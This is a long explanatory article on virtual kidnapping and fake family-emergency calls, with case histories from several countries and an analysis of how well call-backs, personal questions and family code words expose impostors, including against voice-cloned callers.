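Jose Ramirez, a retired New York police officer, had just completed an Ironman triathlon in Cancun in December 2013 when he got a call at one in the morning. According to Softpedia, the caller claimed to belong to the Zeta cartel, demanded a $10,000 "fine" and threatened to frame him for drug possession and murder. Over three days Ramirez moved to another hotel, gave up his phone, bought a new one and went to withdraw the money. Meanwhile, callers told his wife they would break his legs and kill him, according to Marathon Handbook's *From Kidnapping to Kona*. She could not reach him because only the callers had his new number. She phoned the police, who brought in the FBI, and Ramirez was found unharmed.

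Lincoln Daily News' *Virtual Kidnapping* (2014), a reprint of the FBI's article about the case, says the callers coerce people "to isolate themselves from their families". In this version of the scam, the caller frightens the traveller into hiding, then uses the traveller's absence to frighten the family. TorchStone points out that this costs the gang little, because the traveller pays for the hotel room and the gang doesn't need a safe house or guards.

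Erik Arbuthnot, the FBI agent who investigated the 2015 calls, told Kushner about a California mechanic and his wife who had just checked into a hotel in Tijuana when the room phone rang. The caller accused them of working for a rival cartel. He sent the husband by taxi to a convenience store to buy a prepaid phone and throw away his own, and sent the wife to a different hotel without her phone. Neither could now reach the other on their usual phone, and each believed the cartel had the other. The caller then had each of them phone the other's family for ransom, and several relatives wired thousands of dollars. The scam ended nearly eight hours after it began, when a relative contacted the authorities and two FBI agents knocked on the wife's door.

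Scammers can also use a video call to guard their victims. Riviera Maya News' *Extortionists From Prison Held 5 Carpenters in Cancun Hotel Via Video Call* describes five men who had travelled to Cancun to work at a shopping centre. Inmates of a Mexico City prison kept them in a hotel this way. Police traced the carpenters' phones to the hotel, and the manager let the officers in.

Daniel Gartland, an FBI crisis negotiator in Milwaukee, has also seen gentler methods. In Milwaukee Magazine's *Inside the Milwaukee FBI’s Efforts to Fight ‘Virtual Kidnapping’*, he gives the example of telling someone they have won a lottery and must collect the prize somewhere phones aren't allowed. The cases he worked on lasted from half a day to three days. Another trick is to pose as the phone company and ask the relative to switch off the phone for a few hours of "maintenance". Warnings about this trick have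 circulated for years, but named and dated cases are much rarer than for the hotel version.

A scammer can block a call-back check without taking the relative's phone, by keeping her on the line. In AARP's account of the Los Angeles woman whose screen showed her sister's name, two callers phoned the sisters, aged 34 and 32, at the same time and told each that the other had been kidnapped. The older sister sent $1,750 in four payments through phone apps, the younger sent $700, and both heard similar noises in the background. AARP says the two had a habit of checking in with each other after a night out, which ought to have protected them. But each was on the phone with her own "kidnapper", so a call between them would probably have gone unanswered, and if it had got through, each would have heard a terrified sister.

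In 2016, callers used the same method on the Freeman family of White Plains, Maryland, targeting one relative after another. Kiauna Freeman, a student at the University of Maryland, got a call threatening to kill her 15-year-old brother unless she wired $450. She paid, and the caller ordered her to stay on the line. Her parents then got a call claiming that she was the hostage, according to WSOC-TV.

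### Students told to hide

The largest ransoms come from a version aimed at Chinese students abroad. A caller poses as a Chinese police officer or other official and persuades the student that she is involved in a legal case. He tells her to stop contacting her family, keep her whereabouts secret, and eventually photograph herself posing as a captive.

In late December 2023 a 17-year-old exchange student disappeared from his host family's home in Riverdale, Utah. His parents in China had received a ransom photo and paid $80,000 before they contacted his school, which reported him missing, according to *Missing exchange student found cold and scared* (Croft, Engel and Smart). Riverdale police at first believed someone had taken him by force, the Associated Press (2024) reported. They found him alone in a tent in the mountains about 25 miles away. Other officers had met him earlier, but he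 didn't tell them he was under duress, and nobody told his host family or Riverdale's police about the encounter, according to the Standard-Examiner.

Police in New South Wales, Australia, knew of eight such cases in the first seven months of 2020, in which relatives overseas paid a total of A$3.2 million (CNN, 2020). The students rented hotel rooms and recorded themselves bound and blindfolded, and their parents paid when they couldn't reach them (Newshub, 2020). One payment was A$2 million. The other seven families lost an average of about A$170,000 each, compared with roughly $750 per victim in the Hotel Tango calls that didn't involve a cash drop. In May 2020, federal police said they were investigating at least 25 cases of this kind, according to the South China Morning Post.

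SBS's *Inside the scam coercing scared students into faking their own kidnappings* reports that the Australian cases fell after a media campaign. The pandemic had also sent many Chinese students home by then, so the campaign's effect is unclear. The cases later came back.

A more recent case shows how much preparation the callers will do. In May 2026 false officials had a 21-year-old student in Hong Kong ask her father for money, supposedly as proof of funds for her studies, and he transferred HK$1.4 million. On 31 May she flew to Bangkok, checked into a hotel, and staged and filmed her own abduction there. Her father received the video with a demand for another HK$3 million, according to *犯罪团伙诱骗21岁中国女留学生赴泰国* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. The family went to the Hong Kong police, and Thai police traced the daughter to the hotel. Security footage and witnesses showed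 that no kidnapper had gone in or out of her room. Lo (2026), in *Scammers posing as police dupe 42 mainland students in Hong Kong*, adds that she had attended anti-scam courses at her university. The 42 students in Lo's title lost money to false officials in the first three months of 2026, but most scams of this kind don't involve a staged kidnapping.

In these cases nearly every check a parent can make over the phone fails, because the person in the video is the real relative. A parent who reached the student might hear her real voice and get correct answers to questions about her childhood while she was still following the false officials' instructions. Advice to the family comes late, and the student is the one who can stop the scheme, by ignoring an official who tells her to hide from her parents. Thai police gave the public much the same warning.

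### How much silence should worry a parent

How much an unanswered call raises the chance that a kidnapping is real depends on why nobody answered. Suppose, with invented figures, that a parent who calls and texts for a few minutes can't reach the relative in 95% of real cases and 30% of fake ones. Failing to reach the relative is then about 3.2 times as likely in a real case as in a fake one, a likelihood ratio of 95/30.

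Out of 100,000 such calls, 100 are real, and in 95 of those the parent cannot reach the child. The other 99,900 are fake, and in 29,970 of those the parent also cannot reach the child. So 95 of the 30,065 parents who cannot reach their child are facing a real kidnapping, or about 1 in 316. That is about three times the original 1 in 1,000, but the call is still almost certainly fake.

If the caller has made the relative unreachable, a call to the relative has a 95% chance of going unanswered whether the kidnapping is real or fake. The silence may feel alarming, but the chance that the kidnapping is real stays at 1 in 1,000.

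The starting figure matters more than either ratio. The Los Angeles police figures, about one real kidnapping for every ten fakes, probably overstate the chance that an unexpected call is about a real kidnapping, but nobody knows by how much. The table uses both figures and adds a longer wait, assuming that only 5% of relatives who are free and left alone are still out of reach after several hours.

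| Chance that the kidnapping is real before checking | Silence for a few minutes (95% against 30%) | Silence for several hours (95% against 5%) | Silence the caller arranged (95% against 95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 316 | 1 in 54 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 11 | 1 in 4 | 2 in 3 | 1 in 11 |

A few minutes of silence should therefore change a parent's mind very little. A long unexplained silence is serious unless the caller caused it, and the parent usually doesn't know whether that is so. If callers arrange the silence in one fake case out of five, the ratio after several hours falls from 19 to about 4, and the 2 in 3 chance in the table falls to about 3 in 10.

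Some details help tell the two apart. A caller who learned the daughter's name from her mother during the call can't have talked the daughter into hiding beforehand. A son who is alone at a Mexican resort or studying overseas is much more likely to have been persuaded to go silent. Real kidnappings are also more common in some of those places, so the family has good reason to call the police either way.

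### Calls that reach the wrong person

On older British landlines, a call ended at once only if the caller hung up. If the recipient hung up, the exchange kept the line open for a while, sometimes for minutes, so that someone could put down the phone in the hall and pick it up again in the bedroom. Fraudsters posing as bank staff or police used this delay by telling the target to hang up and ring the number on the back of the bank card, then staying on the line and playing a recorded dial tone. When the target dialled the number, an accomplice answered.

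The trick became common enough that police and banks issued nationwide warnings, and from about 2014 phone companies cut the delay to a few seconds. Calling back from a different phone defeats it completely, as does waiting before calling. The trick doesn't work on mobiles, because either person can end the call.

Malware can do something similar on a smartphone, and South Korea has the best-documented cases. The target installs what looks like an app from a bank or lender, often to apply for a cheap loan, and allows it to handle phone calls. When the target later dials the real bank, the app connects the call to the gang while the screen shows the bank's number. Security researchers have collected thousands of samples of this malware. Google's and Apple's app stores block most such apps, so people who install apps only from there run much less risk. Calling from somebody else's phone avoids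 the problem if the target's own phone is infected.

Criminals can also attack the relative's number instead of the parent's phone. In a *SIM swap*, a criminal persuades or bribes phone company staff to move a number to his own SIM card, so that calls to the number ring his phone. The FBI recorded about 1,100 SIM-swap complaints in 2023, out of some 880,000 complaints of all kinds. Most SIM swappers want the security codes that banks and cryptocurrency exchanges send by text. The owner may notice the attack because her phone loses service. Many phone companies let customers lock their number with a PIN.

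*Call forwarding* takes less effort, because the criminal only has to persuade the relative to dial a short code that sends her calls elsewhere. In 2024 India's telecoms department told phone companies to switch off forwarding by code because of this kind of fraud.

All four methods suit bank fraud better than family fraud. Any confident accomplice can answer a call meant for a bank because the customer expects a stranger, but a mother who rings her daughter expects to hear her daughter's voice. Emptying a bank account can also bring in enough money to justify a SIM swap or weeks of work on an infected phone, while the ransom in a fake kidnapping is usually much smaller.

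A virtual kidnapper who diverted the daughter's line would not need to imitate her, because he could answer her calls himself. A man's voice on her number would seem to prove that he had her. None of the cases described here worked that way, but the possibility is a good reason to check with a second person before drawing conclusions from who picks up.

### What a clone would add

A voice clone would remove the main obstacle to using these methods on families, which is that the accomplice doesn't sound like the relative. If a gang controlled the daughter's number, it could answer her mother's call-back with a live clone and confirm the story. This fits a family emergency scam best, because the mother is calling to hear from her daughter whether she has really been arrested. In a fake kidnapping, a few sobs in the daughter's voice would be enough. A call-back normally protects parents because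 the scammer isn't on the new call. Without that protection, a parent could only test whether the speaker knew things the daughter would know.

A scammer who can't stop a daughter from answering her phone can still convince her parent in advance that she won't. Scammers already do this by text in the "Hi Mum" messages that spread in Britain and Australia. A supposed son or daughter writes that their phone is lost or broken, gives a new number and soon asks for money. A cloned voice message would make the story more believable and give the parent a reason not to try the old number. Calling that number anyway takes a few seconds, and the real relative will often answer.

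None of the police or press accounts discussed here includes a cloned voice on a diverted call, or a cloned message that explained a relative's silence. The closest case is that of the Freemans in 2016, which involved a human impostor. *Schools warn of 'virtual kidnapping' scam targeting parents* (Binkley, 2016) reports that while the callers kept Kiauna on one line, they put her parents on with a woman who claimed to be her, sounded similar and pleaded with them to pay. The parents lost $1,300. A voice clone would spare the gang from finding a woman who sounded similar, but it would not make the hard part, keeping the real daughter busy, any easier.

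### Who else can find the relative

When a phone call can't establish whether the relative is safe, the best evidence comes from someone who can see the relative and whom the caller doesn't control. That person's answer doesn't depend on the relative's phone, so it is still useful if the battery is flat, the number is spoofed or the SIM has been swapped.

When the relative cannot be reached, an employer is often the fastest way to check that they are safe. A woman named Sampson told NBC Montana that there was "no doubt" the voice on her phone was her daughter's. She ran next door to her sister, who secretly dialled 911. Police told the family to ring the daughter's workplace, which confirmed after a few uncertain moments that she was there, according to Moneywise. Sampson paid nothing. Schools can do the same for a younger child. In the Utah case, the parents contacted the school only after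 they had sent the $80,000, and by then the boy had gone.

A second person can help find the relative and check that she is speaking freely. When Rachel Mendelstein (the name Kushner gave her) reached her daughter at university, she feared that a kidnapper was holding a gun to the girl's head. She asked for a video call, and when that didn't fully reassure her, she had her daughter bring a friend to the phone. A kidnapper can force a victim to say she is safe, but would find it much harder to arrange a second voice and a view of the room as well.

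Police can go to the relative's door, which works even if the relative is asleep. Officers woke Simone Boustead that way, and her father never paid. It helps to phone the police where the relative lives. Jeremy Vincent, a psychologist in Tallahassee, Florida, got a midnight call that his phone labelled as his mother's. A man told him that she was tied up at her home in Missouri, and that he would kill her if Vincent called the police. Vincent noticed that he couldn't hear her three dogs barking, so he hung up and dialled 911. That connected him to the emergency service in his own city, and he had to start again with the police in Rolla, where she lives. He waited about 15 minutes, thinking he might have condemned her to death. Officers found her safe at home, and she says in AARP's *Crooks Threaten Mother's Safety in Virtual-Kidnapping Scam* that she had fallen asleep on the sofa.

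When she phoned to reassure him, his screen showed her name, as it had when the scammer called. He answered but at first wouldn't speak. Spoofing can make people distrust real calls, so it would have been better if an officer had let him speak to her on the police line.

Families with relatives in other towns can save those towns' police numbers in advance. For a relative abroad, the FBI has staff in other countries who work with local police, as they did for Ramirez. Gartland says the bureau treats every virtual kidnapping as a real abduction until it can show otherwise, so parents don't have to decide which it is before they call.

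Police involvement doesn't always prevent payment. Officers came to the Freemans and guided them through the call, but they still wired the $1,300 before anyone had found Kiauna on campus. In May 2026, a father named Young spent 30 hours driving around eastern Washington and Idaho to raise a ransom. He had wired $13,000 by the time a banker in Pullman and the local police stepped in and had someone reach his daughter, who was safe at home, The Spokesman-Review reported.

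## Personal questions and code words: how a shared secret tests a caller

A parent who can't reach the relative, or who suspects that someone has tampered with the line, can still test the caller with a personal question or a code word. A voice clone copies sound and not memory, so even an impostor with a perfect copy of a daughter's voice has to find out what her grandfather used to call her.

### Proof of life in real kidnappings

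People who negotiate with real kidnappers use the same test. Davidson (2013), in *Family First*, advised aid agencies to collect proof-of-life questions from field workers before sending them abroad, and keep the questions and answers in a sealed envelope. Only the worker and a few close people should know the answers, and the worker must be able to remember them under stress. Davidson's examples include the name of a childhood holiday home and a brother's nickname, partly because a happy memory may lift a hostage's spirits. Davidson ruled out birth dates, first schools and the names of boyfriends or girlfriends, which strangers can find on social networks. If captors hold several people, each question must concern a time before the hostages met, or the captors could press one of them to guess another's answer.

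The kidnapper can ask the hostage the question and bring back her answer himself, even the next day, without putting her on the phone. A correct answer shows that he has access to a living hostage, whatever anyone on the call sounds like. Each question works only once, because afterwards he knows the answer.

In 2013 Davidson considered a phone call the best proof of life. AI has since made recordings suspect, and Humanitarian Outcomes' *Abduction, kidnapping and hostage situations* (2025) advises agencies to ask for a specific, intimate detail that the kidnappers are unlikely to know. It recommends getting new questions from the family as the case goes on, and considering ending negotiations if no credible proof arrives. It also suggests agreeing on a code word with the kidnappers, so that the agency can recognise them when they ring back and avoid bargaining with impostors.

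A virtual kidnapper is not holding the supposed victim, so he cannot get the answer to a personal question from them. He has to guess, look the answer up or make an excuse for not giving it.

### Why a pet's name is a weaker test than it was

Older advice to families adopted the negotiators' practice of asking a question, but the questions it suggested were less carefully chosen. When the FBI and the New York police warned about virtual kidnapping in January 2015, a police official told people to demand the relative's middle name, according to CBS News' *FBI, NYPD Warn Of 'Virtual Kidnapping' Scam*. The Independent printed the FBI's tips from the same warning, which include asking "How do I know my loved one is okay?" A caller can answer that by playing the scream again. In Spain, Policía Nacional's *Secuestro Virtual* (2017) recommends asking the supposed hostage's age and birthplace.

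Facts like a middle name or a pet's name are easy to research, but most callers at the time had done no research. The Spanish police said the gangs, some of them phoning from Chile, dialed numbers at random and might make hundreds of calls a day. A caller who knows Emily's name only because her mother blurted it out doesn't know her middle name or her dog's name.

A caller with a cloned voice has usually studied the family, because he needed a recording to clone. The video that gave him the daughter's voice may also show the dog, and the caption may include its name. So a question about the dog is weakest against the callers with the most convincing voices. Posting little online doesn't fully protect a family, because scammers use leaked as well as public information to make a story believable, as Brazil's Polícia Federal warns. Websites have often used a first pet or first school as a security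 question, so the answer may be in a stolen customer database.

The target may also have given the scammers the answer in an earlier call. Noboribetsu City's *家族の絆・地域のつながりで詐欺を防ぐ* (2017), a page from the Japanese city's newsletter, describes a typical script for the "it's me" scam. A false police officer phones first, says the target's son has had a car accident, and asks for the son's name and date of birth to confirm his identity. The "son" calls next and says he needs money for a settlement, which a "colleague" will collect. If the mother tests him by asking for his birthday, a correct answer doesn't show that he is her son, because she gave the date to the first caller.

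A question about today is harder for a scammer to research than one about the past. ConnectSafely's *Quick-Guide to Virtual Kidnapping Scams* (2023) recommends noting what family members are wearing when they leave the house. If the caller refuses to put the relative on, the target can ask him to describe her clothes. This works better for a child who left for school that morning than for a grown daughter in another city, and in either case the caller could reasonably guess "jeans".

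Some official advice is against questioning the caller. The Embassy of Spain in Mexico's *Protocolo de actuación ante intentos de extorsiones telefónicas*, which draws on Mexican police manuals, tells Spaniards in Mexico to let the extortionist talk without interrupting or challenging him, reveal nothing, and then contact relatives from another phone. Someone who asks nothing is less likely to give anything away, but has to listen to the threats without being able to test them.

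### How code words reached family advice

Many families first used code words for school pickup. Allison Parshall, an editor, describes hers in Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word*. If an adult turned up at her elementary school and claimed her parents had sent him, she was to ask for the word. She doesn't think the family ever needed it. It now serves mostly to protect her parents, who can ask for it if someone pretends to be her.

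Police in Japan were recommending code words against telephone fraud before voice cloning was a public worry. The Noboribetsu newsletter of December 2017 told families to agree on a word and keep a note of it near the phone, and police in neighbouring Muroran had printed a sheet for this. The Osaka Prefectural Police flyer *オレオレ詐欺* (2020) recommends family questions or a code word when a caller blames a cold for his strange voice. Hokkaido Police's *見守りカードの作り方* (2022) includes a cut-out card with spaces for the word and a relative's phone number, and instructions to tape it to the telephone.

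Japanese police had good reason to choose this defence, because the "it's me" caller claims to be the relative and has to hold a conversation, so the mother can ask him for the word. In a fake kidnapping, the supposed hostage may be on the line for only a few seconds while a threatening stranger does the rest of the talking, so there may be little chance to ask.

That may be one reason why code words rarely appeared in older advice on virtual kidnapping. The FBI's older lists, the Spanish police brochure and the embassy's protocol don't include them. An exception came in March 2019, when *'Virtual kidnapping' is on the rise* (Holohan, 2019) reported that Theresa Payton, an American security consultant, had recommended a family code word "that people can't guess on social media". Payton was worried about scammers who researched their targets, not cloned voices. Mexican advice on real kidnapping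 contains something close to a code word. ANTAD's *La extorsión y el secuestro en México*, slides for a retail-industry security symposium, recommends that families keep key questions and answers known only to them.

American authorities began recommending code words when voice cloning became a worry. In May 2023 Los Angeles County's DCBA told residents to set up a code word and ask for it "before you do anything else", though it listed calling the relative first. In December 2024 the FBI put a secret word or phrase at the top of its tips on AI fraud. A year later, *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims in Virtual Kidnapping* (2025) added a code word to the FBI's advice on fake kidnappings.

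Code words are older than voice cloning, but virtual kidnapping cases provide almost no evidence of how well they work. As far as their accounts show, Sobel, Mueller, DeStefano, Johnson and Del Mastro never asked a caller for one. DeStefano asked senators how often anyone stops a loved one in despair to check who they are, and answered "more than likely, never".

### Asking for the word

Neither FBI notice explains who should ask for the word or what to do if no one gives it. The person who decides about the money should ask. If the caller claims to be the relative, the question is "What's our word?" For a call from a kidnapper, Payton suggested saying "tell my kid to tell me the secret code word". This follows the negotiators' method, because the kidnapper can relay the answer.

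This deals with most excuses a caller might offer. If he says "she's gagged", the target can tell him to ask her and pass the answer on. "There's no time" is an odd excuse from a supposed kidnapper who wants to be paid, since getting the word from her takes seconds and would make payment more likely. But a real hostage might be unconscious or too frightened to remember, and a real kidnapper might refuse out of anger, so the target should treat an excuse the same as a missing word.

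A caller can blame a strange voice on a cold or a bad line, but that doesn't explain why a son doesn't know the code word. A vaguer challenge has no set answer to check, so a confident reply can be enough, as a case in Japan Post Bank's *オレオレ詐欺（振込型）の犯罪事例* shows. A woman in her fifties thought that the "son" who phoned about his new number sounded wrong, and she questioned him. He told her it wasn't an "it's me" scam. She reasoned that a criminal would never mention the scam himself, and saved the new number. The next day he said he had borrowed money to buy shares and had to repay it at once, and she transferred 980,000 yen.

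Both this caller and the one in the Osaka flyer began by saying their phone number had changed and asked for money only in a later call. *Scientific American* suggests asking for the code word when a relative calls in alarm or under pressure, particularly about money. A family following that advice would miss the first call, which is more useful to catch because once the mother has saved the new number under her son's name, her call-back check reaches the scammer. A family could reasonably ask for the word whenever a relative reports a new number.

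The target can also give the code word away, as parents in 2015 gave away their children's names. Asking "Is it pineapple, sweetheart?" reveals it. Hints such as "the place we went when you were ten" help a caller who has seen the holiday photographs, and letting him guess repeatedly helps any caller. The safest course is to ask once, say nothing that narrows the answer, and not correct a wrong one.

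A recorded clip fails the test even if the caller scripts the target's side of the conversation, as Del Mastro's did, because the word isn't in the script. With a live clone, the result depends on what the impostor knows:

| Who is speaking | Pet's name | Agreed word |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded clip | No answer | No answer |
| Live clone, run by a stranger who has read the family's posts | Often right | Wrong or an excuse |
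| Live clone, run by someone close to the family | Right | Possibly right |

A scammer could also get the code word from the real relative. If Kiauna Freeman's mother had asked the impostor for a code word in 2016, the callers could have demanded it from Kiauna, whom they had on another line, and passed it to the impostor within seconds. This didn't happen in any of the cases above, but if a caller has the relative on another line, the right word wouldn't prove that anyone was holding her. A code word also wouldn't help in the staged kidnappings of Chinese students, who could give the right word themselves.

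### Variations on the word

Some families use a question and an agreed answer. Tanya Lewis, another *Scientific American* editor, suggested one to her family, and a relative immediately typed the answer into the group chat. They had to choose another because the answer was now in writing. A family has an equally good reason to replace the answer after anyone says it to a doubtful caller, just as a negotiator can't reuse a proof-of-life question.

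The family can also agree on a false answer. If the dog is called Max and the agreed answer is "Biscuit", a caller who has studied the daughter's posts will say "Max" and fail the test. The drawback is that a real relative has to remember, while frightened, to give the false answer.

Fukuoka Prefectural Police's *オレオレ詐欺* recommends slipping the agreed words into ordinary conversation and watching the reaction. One of its examples is "Where are we going on our next trip?" The impostor may not realise he is being tested, which matters to a target who is afraid of angering him. The method needs a supposed relative who will chat, so it suits "it's me" calls better than virtual kidnapping calls.

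A *duress word*, by contrast, lets a relative signal that she is in real danger and can't speak freely. One could have helped Rachel Mendelstein when she doubted that her daughter was really safe. In a family with no cat, for example, "Did you feed the cat?" would sound natural to anyone listening. The absence of the signal is reassuring only if the daughter would have remembered to give it.

Ben Guarino, who wrote the *Scientific American* article, and his brother use an authenticator app, which generates a new six-digit code every 30 seconds from a stored secret and the current time. One asks for "your number", the other reads out the first three digits, and the first replies with the last three. This identifies each brother to the other, and an eavesdropper can't reuse the digits a minute later. A random guess at three digits has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. But both brothers need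 their phones, and in a typical family emergency story the grandson has lost his phone or is calling from a police station, so the code couldn't confirm the story even if it were true.

A plain word has a similar problem if it is too common. Arminda Downey-Mavromatis, also at the magazine, found that her partner could imagine hostage-takers accidentally using any word she suggested. "Pizza" is a poor choice because an impostor could say it by chance and pass the test, which should rarely happen.

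### What a right or a missing word is worth

Suppose, hypothetically, that a real relative in trouble gives the right code word in 80 of 100 calls, and an impostor gives it in 1 of 100. The relative might fail because of fear, forgetting or a kidnapper who refuses to ask for the word. The right word is 80 times as likely from a genuine caller as from an impostor. The caller fails to give the right word in 20 of 100 genuine calls and 99 of 100 fake ones, so a failure cuts the odds that the call is genuine to about a fifth of what they were.

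A parent who thought the two equally likely would move to about 99% after a right word and 17% after a missing one. Other starting points give different results:

| Chance that the emergency is real, before asking | After the right word | After a missing word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 11, from the Los Angeles police figures | 89% | 2% |
| 50% | 99% | 17% |
| 90% | 99.9% | 65% |

The bottom row describes a parent like Del Mastro, who had no doubts. If the caller failed to give the code word, such a parent would still think the kidnapping more likely than not, and one who wanted to believe the excuse about the gag could easily do so. On the figures used earlier, the same parent would put the chance of a kidnapping at about 3% if the relative answered their own phone normally. A call that the relative answers is therefore a better defense, on these numbers, than a safe word, which Stay Safe Online,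 the National Cybersecurity Alliance's website, describes as "our best defense against AI-powered scams".

The same arithmetic shows what has happened to the pet's name. Suppose a real relative gives it 95 times in 100. A caller who dialled at random might manage it twice in 100, and one who has studied the family 60 times. From even odds:

| Test | After a right answer | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
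| Code word | 99% | 17% |
| Pet's name, caller who dialled at random | 98% | 5% |
| Pet's name, caller who has studied the family | 61% | 11% |

In 2015, asking for the dog's name tested a caller about as well as asking for a code word. If the caller has researched the family, a right answer is only slight evidence that the call is genuine. A wrong answer is still useful, and on these figures it is stronger evidence of a scam than a missing code word, because people forget an agreed word more easily than their dog's name. A target whose "daughter" can't give the code word can therefore ask for the dog's name as well. If she fails both tests, the chance that the call is genuine falls from 50% to under 3%, provided the two failures are independent. They often won't be, since a hostage too terrified to remember the word may be too terrified to say anything.

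A right answer is weaker evidence if impostors often know the word. If they had it five times in 100, because a relative had leaked it or an insider was behind the call, a right answer would multiply the odds of a real emergency by 16 instead of 80. A missing word is also weaker evidence of fraud when real relatives often fail to produce it. If only half of them could, a missing word would merely halve the odds, and the parent who began at 50% would still put the chance of a real emergency at about one in three. That is too high to ignore and far too low to justify paying, but the parent can reduce the uncertainty by phoning the relative.

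## Do families set, remember and ask for a code word?

The odds for a correct or missing code word apply only when somebody asks for it. The family must already have agreed on a word, and the person who gets the call must remember to ask for it and refuse to pay if the answer is wrong. No published trial seems to have tested how often this happens, with or without a cloned voice, and no target in the well-known kidnapping calls asked for a code word. The evidence is a few cases in which somebody asked a question, plus surveys and experiments that each cover a single step, most of them designed for other purposes.

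### Cases in which someone did ask

The closest thing to a field report is *Intergenerational Support for Deepfake Scams Targeting Older Adults* (LaRubbio, Lanter and colleagues, 2025), which is based on focus groups with 37 people aged 70 to 94 in an independent living facility in the northeastern United States. One woman described a recent call from a "grandson" who sounded hurt that she didn't know his name. She asked, "I have three grandsons, so which one are you?" and he hung up.

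She asked the caller a personal question rather than asking for a code word, and the caller seems to have known nothing about the family. A caller who had cloned a grandson's voice would have known which grandson he was impersonating.

A case from business is better evidence about clones. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that a Ferrari executive had taken a call from someone who sounded like the company's chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, down to the southern Italian accent. The executive asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier, and the call ended at once. The voice could hold a conversation, so it wasn't a recorded clip, yet a question was still enough to stop the scam. But the executive already had doubts when he asked, and nobody was threatening to hurt his family.

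The best-known case of a family code word working happened in person. In November 2018 a man in a car told a girl in San Tan Valley, Arizona, that her brothers had been in a serious accident and that she should come with him. She asked for the family's code word. He didn't know it and drove off, according to the Pinal County Sheriff's Office.

All three people asked for the code word early, before they were caught up in the scammer's story. Their cases also made good news, and a family whose code word failed, or who forgot they had one, has less reason to tell a reporter.

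### How many families have a word

In September 2024 Starling Bank, a British online bank, launched a campaign urging people to agree on a "safe phrase" with family and friends. It published a survey of about 3,000 British adults, in which 28% said an AI voice-cloning scam had targeted them in the past year and 46% didn't know such scams existed. These figures don't show how many families had a phrase, and the 28% depends on people's guesses about how a voice was made. Starling paid for the survey and had a direct interest in preventing fraud, since British banks were about to become liable for refunding most customers tricked into sending a transfer.

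An older Japanese survey comes closer to a count. Osaka Prefecture surveyed 1,000 residents aged 60 and over (*「特殊詐欺被害防止」に関するアンケート分析結果概要*, 2020). Only 336 took any precautions against phone fraud. Of those, 88 said they discussed precautions within the family, and the questionnaire gave agreeing on a password as an example. So at most 8.8% of the sample had a password, and the true share was probably lower, because a family can discuss fraud without choosing a word.

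The respondents came from a commercial online panel, which may not represent older people in Osaka. The survey took place before cloned voices were a public worry, so uptake may well be higher now. Many of the 37 Americans in the focus groups had already set up code words with relatives, though LaRubbio and colleagues don't say how many. People who volunteer to talk about scams may also be more careful than others.

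The reasons people gave for doing nothing suggest how a campaign could raise the figure. Of the 664 people in Osaka who took no precautions, about 30% said they didn't know which ones worked, and nearly as many saw no need, for instance because they were confident that nobody could fool them. A campaign can easily tell the first group which precautions work, but the second group is harder to reach.

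Knowing someone who lost money seems to persuade families to set a code word. Oommen and Sharma (2026), in *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, interviewed blind and low-vision Americans about proving their identity to government agencies. One woman, aged 55 to 64, said that callers had used AI-generated voices to target older people she knew with fake family emergencies, and that a neighbour had lost $15,000. Her family then agreed on code words without any organisation suggesting it. The interview doesn't record anyone in the family using them on a real call.

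If families act after hearing of a neighbour's loss, it matters whether the neighbour talks about it. AARP's *4 in 10 Older Americans Have Lost Money to Fraud* (2026), a survey of 1,696 American adults, found that only about 43% of fraud victims had warned others. It also found that 85% of adults lock their phones with a code, a password or a fingerprint. People rarely forget a phone code because they use it many times a day, but a family may forget a code word it has not needed for years.

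### Remembering the word and keeping it secret

In a fake call, only the target needs to remember that the family has a code word and, ideally, what it is, because the relative isn't on the line. A target who has forgotten the word can still ask for it, and may learn something from an excuse or a sudden hang-up. The relative's memory matters when the emergency is real, because a daughter who has forgotten the word will sound like an impostor.

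The nearest evidence on forgetting comes from the security questions that websites use to let people back into their accounts. Schechter, Brush and Egelman tested the questions of four large webmail services in *It's No Secret* (2009), and their participants forgot 20% of their own answers within six months. Bonneau, Bursztein and colleagues studied real account recoveries at Google in *Secrets, Lies, and Account Recovery* (2015) and found that 40% of English-speaking American users couldn't recall their answer when they needed it. For "favourite food", 74% of users gave the right answer after a month, 53% after three months and 47% after a year.

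The invented example used earlier assumed that 80 in 100 real relatives would give the right word. If families did no better than Google's users, only 60 would. A parent who began at 50% would then put the chance of a real emergency at 29% after the caller failed to give the word, rather than the 17% in the earlier example.

Website security questions are only a rough comparison for family code words. A website rejects an answer with a different spelling, while a mother will accept "pineapples" for "pineapple". But someone who forgets their answer to "father's middle name" can work it out again, which isn't possible with an arbitrary word.

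The same two studies measured how often answers could be guessed. In the 2009 study, acquaintances whom the participants wouldn't have trusted with their passwords guessed 17% of the answers. A stranger who tried the five most popular answers would have got 13% right. At Google, a single guess at an English-speaking user's favourite food would have succeeded about 20% of the time.

A code word should be harder to guess, because a caller who hears "What's our word?" doesn't know whether it is a food, a pet or a place. These rates apply more closely to families who use a question with an agreed answer. The acquaintance figure gives anyone worried about an ex-partner or a former carer reason to be cautious.

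The woman whose family adopted code words also gives websites false answers to security questions and memorises them, because the true ones turn up in obituaries and public databases. But the Google researchers found that people who lied to make their answers harder to guess tended to choose the same lies, which made the answers easier to guess overall. People can also give away true answers on social media, where about half of the adults AARP surveyed take online quizzes or surveys or download free apps.

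Writing the code word down is safer at home than at an office. Families tape the Hokkaido police card to the telephone, where visitors can see the word but a caller in another city can't. The card helps only people who take such calls at home on a landline.

Some families already share expressions that could work like a code word without anyone having to memorise one. Kyoto Prefectural Police (2018), in *第３回「守っＴｅｌテーマ」について*, passed on a verse written by the police in Aomori, in the far north of Japan. It tells parents to ask "Who are you?" in the local dialect, because a man who doesn't understand the question is a fake son. The Kyoto police suggested that families elsewhere look for expressions that only they use. A relative who grew up with such an expression will respond to it without effort, and a caller can't easily find it online. However, a caller can bluff his way past a phrase more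 easily than past a request for a set word.

### Asking while frightened

Hany Farid of Berkeley, who worked on the voice-clone experiments with Barrington, has a code word with his wife. He told *Scientific American* that the method works if people have "the clarity of mind to remember to ask". Experiments on stress suggest that they might not.

*The Effects of Acute Stress on Episodic Memory* (Shields, Sazma and colleagues, 2017) combined 113 studies with 6,216 participants. People remembered less when they were stressed just before or during recall, and the loss was greater for emotional than for neutral material. This is a small reason to choose a neutral code word over one drawn from a treasured family memory.

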